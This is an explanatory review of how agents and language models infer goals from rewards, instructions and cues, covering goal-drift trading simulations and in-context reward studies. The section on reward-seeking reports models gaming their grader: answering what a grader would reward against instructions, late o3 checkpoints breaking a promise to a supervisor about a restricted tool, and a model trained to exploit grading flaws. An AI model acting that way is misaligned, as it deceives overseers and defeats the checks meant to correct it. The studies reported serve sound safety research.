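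Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined the two-step task that Wang and colleagues later gave to their network. They showed with simulations that a simple agent can switch actions after an unusual transition without planning, though people often take such a switch as a sign of planning. The agent works out which of the task's two rooms is currently good and then applies a habit, such as "when the left room is good, choose the first action". This works as long as each action still usually leads to the same room.

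The habit stops working when the transitions reverse as well as the rewards. With the probabilities from Wang and colleagues' task, if the left room is more likely to give a reward and the first action usually leads there, the first action is rewarded 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and the second 30%.

| What reverses | Payment for the first action | Payment for the second action | Habit based on the good room |
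|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | Right |
| The rooms' rewards | 30% | 70% | Right, after noticing |
| Which room each action leads to | 30% | 70% | Wrong |
| Both | 70% | 30% | Wrong, after noticing the new good room |

An agent that only tracks how often each action leads to reward will eventually cope with all four rows without inferring anything about rooms. To learn what an agent has inferred, researchers also need to look at how it responds to single events soon after a reversal.

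Recovery times for the two reversals are not directly comparable either. Seeing whether a room gives a reward changes the odds that the rewards have reversed by a factor of 9, but seeing where an action leads changes the odds that the transitions have reversed by a factor of only 3 (0.75/0.25). An agent that expects each to reverse with probability 0.05 per trial therefore needs two surprising reward outcomes in a row to conclude that the rewards have probably reversed, but three surprising transitions in a row to conclude that the transitions have. Even an ideal agent would recover faster from the reward reversal, so researchers should compare each recovery time with an ideal agent's for the same reversal.

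### Changing the goal in a language model's instructions

Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether agents built on language models can change goals partway through a long task. Most of these tests concern goal drift, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. The agents' only information about the task is the text they have received and written so far.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, set a main goal of reducing carbon emissions. It also told the model to pursue profit first and return to the main goal once the fund reached a certain size. The model had to check the fund's size with a tool and notice when to switch. The researchers measured whether it then bought low-emission stocks and whether it sold the high-emission ones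 it already held.

The four models, all from 2024, drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. After 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, it only sometimes failed to sell some of the old stocks. Across models, failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong stocks.

An agent that takes longer to switch goals after more evidence for the old one resembles the agent that needed ten unrewarded visits. But Arike and colleagues found signs of a different cause. When they replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token, drift mostly became much smaller, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's own responses in that phase with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of strings, even though the strings contained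 no evidence about any goal. This suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models released in 2025. These consistently recognized when to switch, and most then drifted little, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully follow the new goal. Drift returned when the models continued from a record that GPT-4o mini had produced. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to perfect adherence within ten steps. The others usually put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, so they had not failed to infer the goal.

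In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal without announcing it. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the original system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. They counted the model as having switched if it almost entirely abandoned profit over the next ten steps.

| Model | Response to the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models | Reliably switched |
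| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it, Qwen3-235B | Consistently kept pursuing profit |

Nothing in the model's input marks the change of goal. The text now begins with an instruction to cut emissions, followed by 15 steps in which the model apparently ignored it. If the model keeps pursuing profit, it is giving its past behavior more weight than its instructions. It may be copying that behavior, or it may be inferring that the user must want profit. This test can't distinguish the two, but both differ from inferring a goal from reward, because the record contains no rewards.

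Prompt wording mattered too. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to be used for that goal. Some of the apparent drift therefore came from the model misunderstanding its goal.

An instructed change tests whether an agent that is told its goal reads the current instruction and follows it, even after a long record of acting otherwise. The new goal is written in the text, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Success can even mean the opposite of what it means in a test of goal inference, since a good agent keeps its goal in drift tests that add pressure, such as emails from unhappy investors, but gives up its old goal in a goal-inference test when that goal stops earning reward.

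With small changes, the same trading simulation could test inference from reward. The prompt would tell the model to maximize its score but not explain how the score is calculated, and the model would see its score after every quarter. The score would follow profit for the first 15 quarters and emissions cuts after that, with no announcement or change to the prompt. Researchers could then measure recovery time as they would for any other agent, and repeat the test with the change after 5 quarters and after 60 to see whether a longer record of profit-based scores makes the model slower to switch.

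## What happens when the cue that identifies the goal is removed or falsified?

The tests in the last two sections changed which outcome earned reward. Researchers can also keep the rewarded outcome, the map and the physics the same and change one goal cue. They can delete the cue, replace it with random values, or reverse it so that it points to the wrong goal. If the agent goes where the false cue points, it was using the cue to choose its goal. If it behaves as before, it was probably relying on something else.

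Suppose the corridor with two ends has an arrow on the wall. In training, each end held the reward in half the episodes, and the arrow always pointed to the rewarded end. The distances, penalties and rewards are the same as before. The table gives the average return of four agents.

| Agent | Arrow correct | Arrow random | Arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow, then stops | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
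| Follows the arrow, then tries the other end if it gets no reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the arrow and searches, starting at the left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always goes left, then stops | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reversing the arrow lowers the scores of the agents that use it by twice as much as randomizing it, because a random arrow is still correct half the time. The drop in score matters more than the score itself, because with a random arrow, the agent that trusts it completely scores the same as the agent that always goes left. The table has no column for a missing arrow because none of these agents has seen the corridor without one, so we can't calculate what they would do.

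### Showing an agent a false reward

AI safety researchers have discussed a version of this test for the reward channel since 2019. They would train an agent that has memory and receives its previous reward as an input, then alter that input at test time so that it no longer matches the original reward.

An agent's expected response to altered rewards depends on where its goal comes from. If training has built the goal into the weights, the agent should either keep pursuing the old objective or do badly on both the old and the new one. If the goal depends on the reward signal, the agent should abandon the old objective and pursue whatever now produces high rewards. Of the four kinds of agent that can look alike in training, only the one that infers its goal from rewards should do this.

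The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never sees its reward, so it shows what pursuing the old objective looks like without the signal. The other sees the reward that each available action would earn next. It is the agent most likely to follow a false signal because it needs neither memory nor exploration to use it. Researchers could also add noise to the signal, or replace it with a fixed function of the reward, to see whether an agent can learn from a number that is related but not equal to its reward.

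The result should depend heavily on what varied in training. An agent whose reward was always at the same end will probably ignore a false reward, while an agent that had to find the rewarded end each time will probably follow it, so the experiment is worth running on both. As in the earlier tests, researchers should sometimes start the agent next to the altered reward, in case it never goes there on its own.

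Parts of this experiment have been done. The bandit network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 fell to chance without its reward input, and the transformers that Fang and Rajan studied still had a map but could no longer find the way to the goal when every recorded reward was zero. Neither experiment showed the agent rewards that pointed to a different goal. Researchers have given false rewards to language models, but those models did not learn the tasks with a reward input in the way the proposal requires.

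### False rewards in a language model's record

A language model can get better at a task by reading a record of its earlier attempts. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the rewards in that record matter. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of automatic tests a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game in which the model carries out school science experiments over many steps.

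In the first experiment, the model Qwen-3.5-9B tried each task repeatedly, 10 times in ScienceWorld and 50 times in the programming sets. Before each attempt, it read earlier attempts and their rewards. Kwon and colleagues compared true rewards with flipped rewards, where the best attempts had the lowest rewards, with rewards drawn at random from the real ones, and with no rewards.

In every version, the model did clearly better with a record than without one, even when the rewards were flipped. On the programming problems, flipped rewards left it only slightly worse than true rewards did. The table gives differences in final score, averaged over 40 tasks per benchmark, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Programming scores run from 0 to 1, and final ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points.

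| Benchmark | True rewards minus random rewards | True rewards minus no rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |
| MBPP+ | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+ | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |

All six intervals include zero, but the last is also consistent with true rewards raising the share of tests passed by 13 percentage points, which would be a useful gain. Kwon and colleagues call the conditions indistinguishable and don't claim to have proved that the effect is zero.

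In this experiment, the rewards can also change what the model writes, and so what its later records contain. Another experiment avoided this by giving six models a fixed record of five attempts at each problem and changing only the rewards. A problem counted as reward-sensitive for a model if the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, with flipped rewards, and with no record. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem were reward-sensitive. In 133, the record helped but true rewards were no better than false ones, and in 213 the record didn't help.

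This count is weaker evidence against reward sensitivity than it appears. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would score highest by chance in at least a third of the cases where the record helped. The actual share was about a tenth, so ties were probably common. A problem that a model solves equally well with any rewards counts against reward sensitivity, even though rewards could not have affected the score.

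### How much a reward changes what the model copies

Kwon and colleagues got a finer measure by asking how strongly the model tends to reproduce an attempt it has seen. For an attempt τ in a record M of ten attempts, they calculated

Δ(τ) = log π(τ | M) − log π(τ | M without τ)

π is the probability that Qwen-3.5-9B writes τ, and the logarithms are averages per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A value of 0.416 means that seeing the attempt makes its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average.

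| Rewards in the record | Δ for the worst attempt | Δ for the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| Reversed for this attempt only | 0.474 | 0.145 |

The model responds to rewards in the sensible direction. A low reward makes it less likely to copy the worst attempt, and a falsely high one makes it more likely. Kwon and colleagues estimate that adding a reward has about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt (0.058 against 0.416). Replacing the worst attempt's true reward with a reversed one has a larger but still modest effect of 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

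Other changes mattered more. The model reproduced the best attempt in 3.0% of its answers, but in 13.2% when that attempt came last in the record. Marking every attempt as a failure reduced the share of answers that copied any of them only from 30.5% to about 27%. With no record, 16.3% of answers matched an attempt by chance. On MBPP+, shuffling the programs in the record or inserting an error into them also had little effect, with scores of 0.243 and 0.242, compared with 0.245 for intact programs. Attempts at a different problem gave 0.122.

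Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate the attempts they see, and that this is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. Their evidence is good, at least for the small and mid-sized models they tested.

Flipping the rewards is a much weaker test of goal inference here, because each prompt told the model its goal by describing the programming problem or the experiment to carry out. The prompt already defined success, so the rewards could only show which attempts had achieved it. A good agent told to write a correct program would keep trying to write one even if flipped rewards favored broken programs.

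### The case that models do learn from rewards

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method shows a model all its previous answers with their rewards and asks it either to try something different or to build on the best answers so far. They tested GPT-4.1 on 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated each step of an answer from 0 to 3. The model solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts. Picking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, even though that method could check answers against the correct rule.

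Song and colleagues also set every reward to zero in one version, and in another removed the rewards and only asked the model for an answer unlike the earlier ones. Performance dropped in both cases, and also when the model saw only its last three attempts.

Neither version isolates the effect of the reward perfectly. The first isn't neutral, because its zeros mark even successful attempts as failures. The second removes the instruction to build on good answers along with the reward. Rewards drawn at random from the real ones, as in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, would have been a cleaner comparison.

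Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on at each step. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29.1%), attention was significantly correlated with an answer's reward, while about 5% would be expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others to failures. This fits the finding that models read rewards, but it doesn't show how much the rewards change their answers.

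Several differences could reconcile the two studies:

- Song and colleagues used larger models, including GPT-4.1. Kwon and colleagues used models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial ones, and note that models above 100 billion weights remain untested.
- In the Game of 24, a separate reward for each step can show where an answer went wrong. In the programming tasks, one number covers the whole program.
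- The wording of the reward matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced ScienceWorld's numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping them hurt the model noticeably more.

Both groups used ScienceWorld, where Song and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini. Giving that model flipped and random rewards there, with the same instructions, would show whether the groups' results disagree because of the models or because of how each group handled the rewards.

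One of Song and colleagues' experiments comes closer to goal inference. The model had to write the abstract of a paper published after its training data ended, and was scored on how much of the real abstract it reproduced. It could not have memorized the abstract, so the score was its main guide to the text that earned reward. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while two methods that don't learn from scores in this way soon levelled off.

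A longer text can reproduce more of an abstract by luck, so rising scores alone don't prove that the model worked out which words earned reward. Repeating the task with random or flipped scores would test this. If the model is using the scores, random ones should stop its improvement and flipped ones should lead it away from the real abstract.

### Does the model pursue the goal or the grader's approval?

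Modern language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores their answers. A model can learn a lot about graders, and this knowledge can act as a goal cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a partly trained model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

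A reward-seeking model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure reward-seeking, researchers need to change that belief and nothing else. Putting a claim about the grader in the prompt is unreliable because models can be suspicious of such claims. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of follow-up questions, makes the same point about any attempt to observe how a model behaves when its oversight changes.

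Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief by further training on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat a false claim as fact. One set describes a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and a developer who prefers ordinary loops. Another set reverses the two preferences. They train one copy of the model on each set and compare how the copies write code:

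grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is the feature, such as list comprehensions, and rate_f is how often the model's code has it instead of its opposite. G is what the grader rewards and D is what the developer prefers. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 points in the direction the grader rewards. A model with a fixed preference for list comprehensions might use them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

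The documents include an opposing preference because, if they described only the grader, a model might write list comprehensions on the assumption that users wanted them too. Here the model has learned that the developer wants the opposite. In other versions, the opposing preference comes from the user or an invented EU regulation.

They applied the test to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

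Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark's team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please.

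These results are strong evidence that a belief about the grader can change what a model does. They aren't evidence of goal inference in the sense used so far, because the model acquired the belief through further training, which changes its weights, rather than from anything it observed while doing the task. The experiments also leave open whether the model could work out the grader's preferences from its scores.

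The results suggest that "inferring the goal from reward" can describe two different agents. One delivery driver uses her payments to work out where the customer wants the parcel. Another takes it wherever she will be paid for taking it, even when she knows that the customer lives elsewhere. Both respond to payments in the same way until the payment system makes a mistake. This distinction doesn't arise for an agent in a simple maze, which has no customer to consider, but it does for a language model, and the late o3 checkpoints behaved more like the second driver. They may have valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues' definition does not separate these two possibilities.

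The method in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* may not stay reliable. In the discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether it works partly because developers don't yet train on the kind of documents it uses to supply the belief, so models haven't learned to distrust them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests supplying the belief another way, by writing the first lines of the model's reasoning, including the claim about the grader, and letting the model continue.

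### Comparing two histories

Run and Ding describe a more general test, the context-contrast score. Researchers show the agent the same observation, o, after two different histories, C and C′, and measure how much its choice of action changes:

Δ(o; C, C′) = D( π(· | o, C), π(· | o, C′) )

Here π gives the probability of each action, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. One such distance, total variation, is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

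Suppose an agent has walked to the left end of the corridor and been returned to the middle, and the reward stays in the same place for the next trial. Histories C and C′ match step for step, except that the agent saw a reward of 1 at the left end in C and 0 in C′. If the agent then goes left with probability 0.9 after C and 0.2 after C′, the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Besides a large score, Run and Ding require the agent to perform better with the history that contains better evidence about the current task. Suppose the left end holds the reward and the agent tries the other end whenever its first choice fails. It earns 0.70 on average after C and 0.35 after C′, so it passes. An agent that responded the opposite way, going left with probability 0.2 after C and 0.9 after C′, would also score 0.7 but would fail because it does worse with the better evidence. The requirement also excludes the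 mouse that goes to the dish when the walls are dark, because the colour of the walls doesn't help it find the reward.

To separate goal inference from dynamics inference, researchers can calculate the score once for a pair of histories that differ only in the rewards, and again for a pair that differ only in how the agent moved when it pressed each key. An agent that infers only the dynamics should score near zero on the first pair and well above zero on the second. Run and Ding recommend training agents on similar pairs so that they practise telling such histories apart.

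Researchers should use an observation where the possible goals require different actions. At most junctions in Fang and Rajan's branching mazes, heading for the root is correct whichever goal is the true one, so even an agent that knew exactly where the reward was would score zero there.

### Why a test of a missing cue can mislead

An agent may do badly without a cue simply because it was never trained without it. If a reward channel always carried a number in training, a blank can disrupt the whole network, including the parts that steer the agent around walls. One control is to leave the cue out of some training episodes. This could also teach the agent to rely on other cues, so researchers should compare it with an agent trained on complete inputs. If the agent is already trained, they can replace the cue with a value from another episode, which looks normal on its own. For text, Run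 and Ding suggest replacing the deleted part with neutral padding of the same length.

A false cue helps here because an agent that follows it will make a particular mistake. In a building with ten possible goal rooms, a confused agent would end up in the falsely cued room about one time in ten, while an agent that reads the cue would go there nearly every time.

An agent may use a cue even if its behavior doesn't change when the cue is removed, because another cue may carry the same information. For example, if an arrow and a written instruction both identify the goal in every training episode, the agent may still find the goal from the instruction when the arrow is removed.

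| What the agent can see | Agent that uses only the arrow | Agent that uses only the instruction | Agent that can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and instruction | Finds the goal | Finds the goal | Finds the goal |
| Instruction only | Lost | Finds the goal | Finds the goal |
| Arrow only | Finds the goal | Lost | Finds the goal |
| Neither | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Removing only the arrow would suggest that the agent in the last column doesn't use it, so the control is to remove the cues separately and together. Making them disagree then shows which one the agent relies on more, as the documents about the grader and the developer did. The language models with flipped rewards need this control too, because their task descriptions identified the goal. A proper test would withhold the description and let the reward alone determine what counts as success. For example, a model could earn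 more reward for sentences with more words beginning with "s", without being told the rule.

Finally, a cue may have little effect because it is such weak evidence that even an ideal agent would hardly respond to it. Suppose an instruction names goal A, and such instructions were right in 95% of training episodes, so the odds are 19 to 1 in A's favour. The agent then receives noisy rewards, and a reward that points to B is three times as likely if B is the goal as if A is. The probability of A is still 0.86 after one such reward and 0.68 after two, and it falls to 0.41 after three. An agent that keeps pursuing A after one or two false rewards is therefore behaving correctly. Experimenters can control for this by calculating how an ideal agent would respond to the same evidence, and increasing the number of false cues until that agent would infer a different goal.

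This explanation doesn't fully account for the small effect of rewards on the programming tasks. The share of tests passed is good evidence of which programs work, and a model could match the best program in its record just by copying it. When Kwon and colleagues chose which attempts went into the record, the highest-scoring attempts led to better programs than the lowest-scoring ones. The rewards therefore contained useful information that the model did not fully use when it had to read them for itself.
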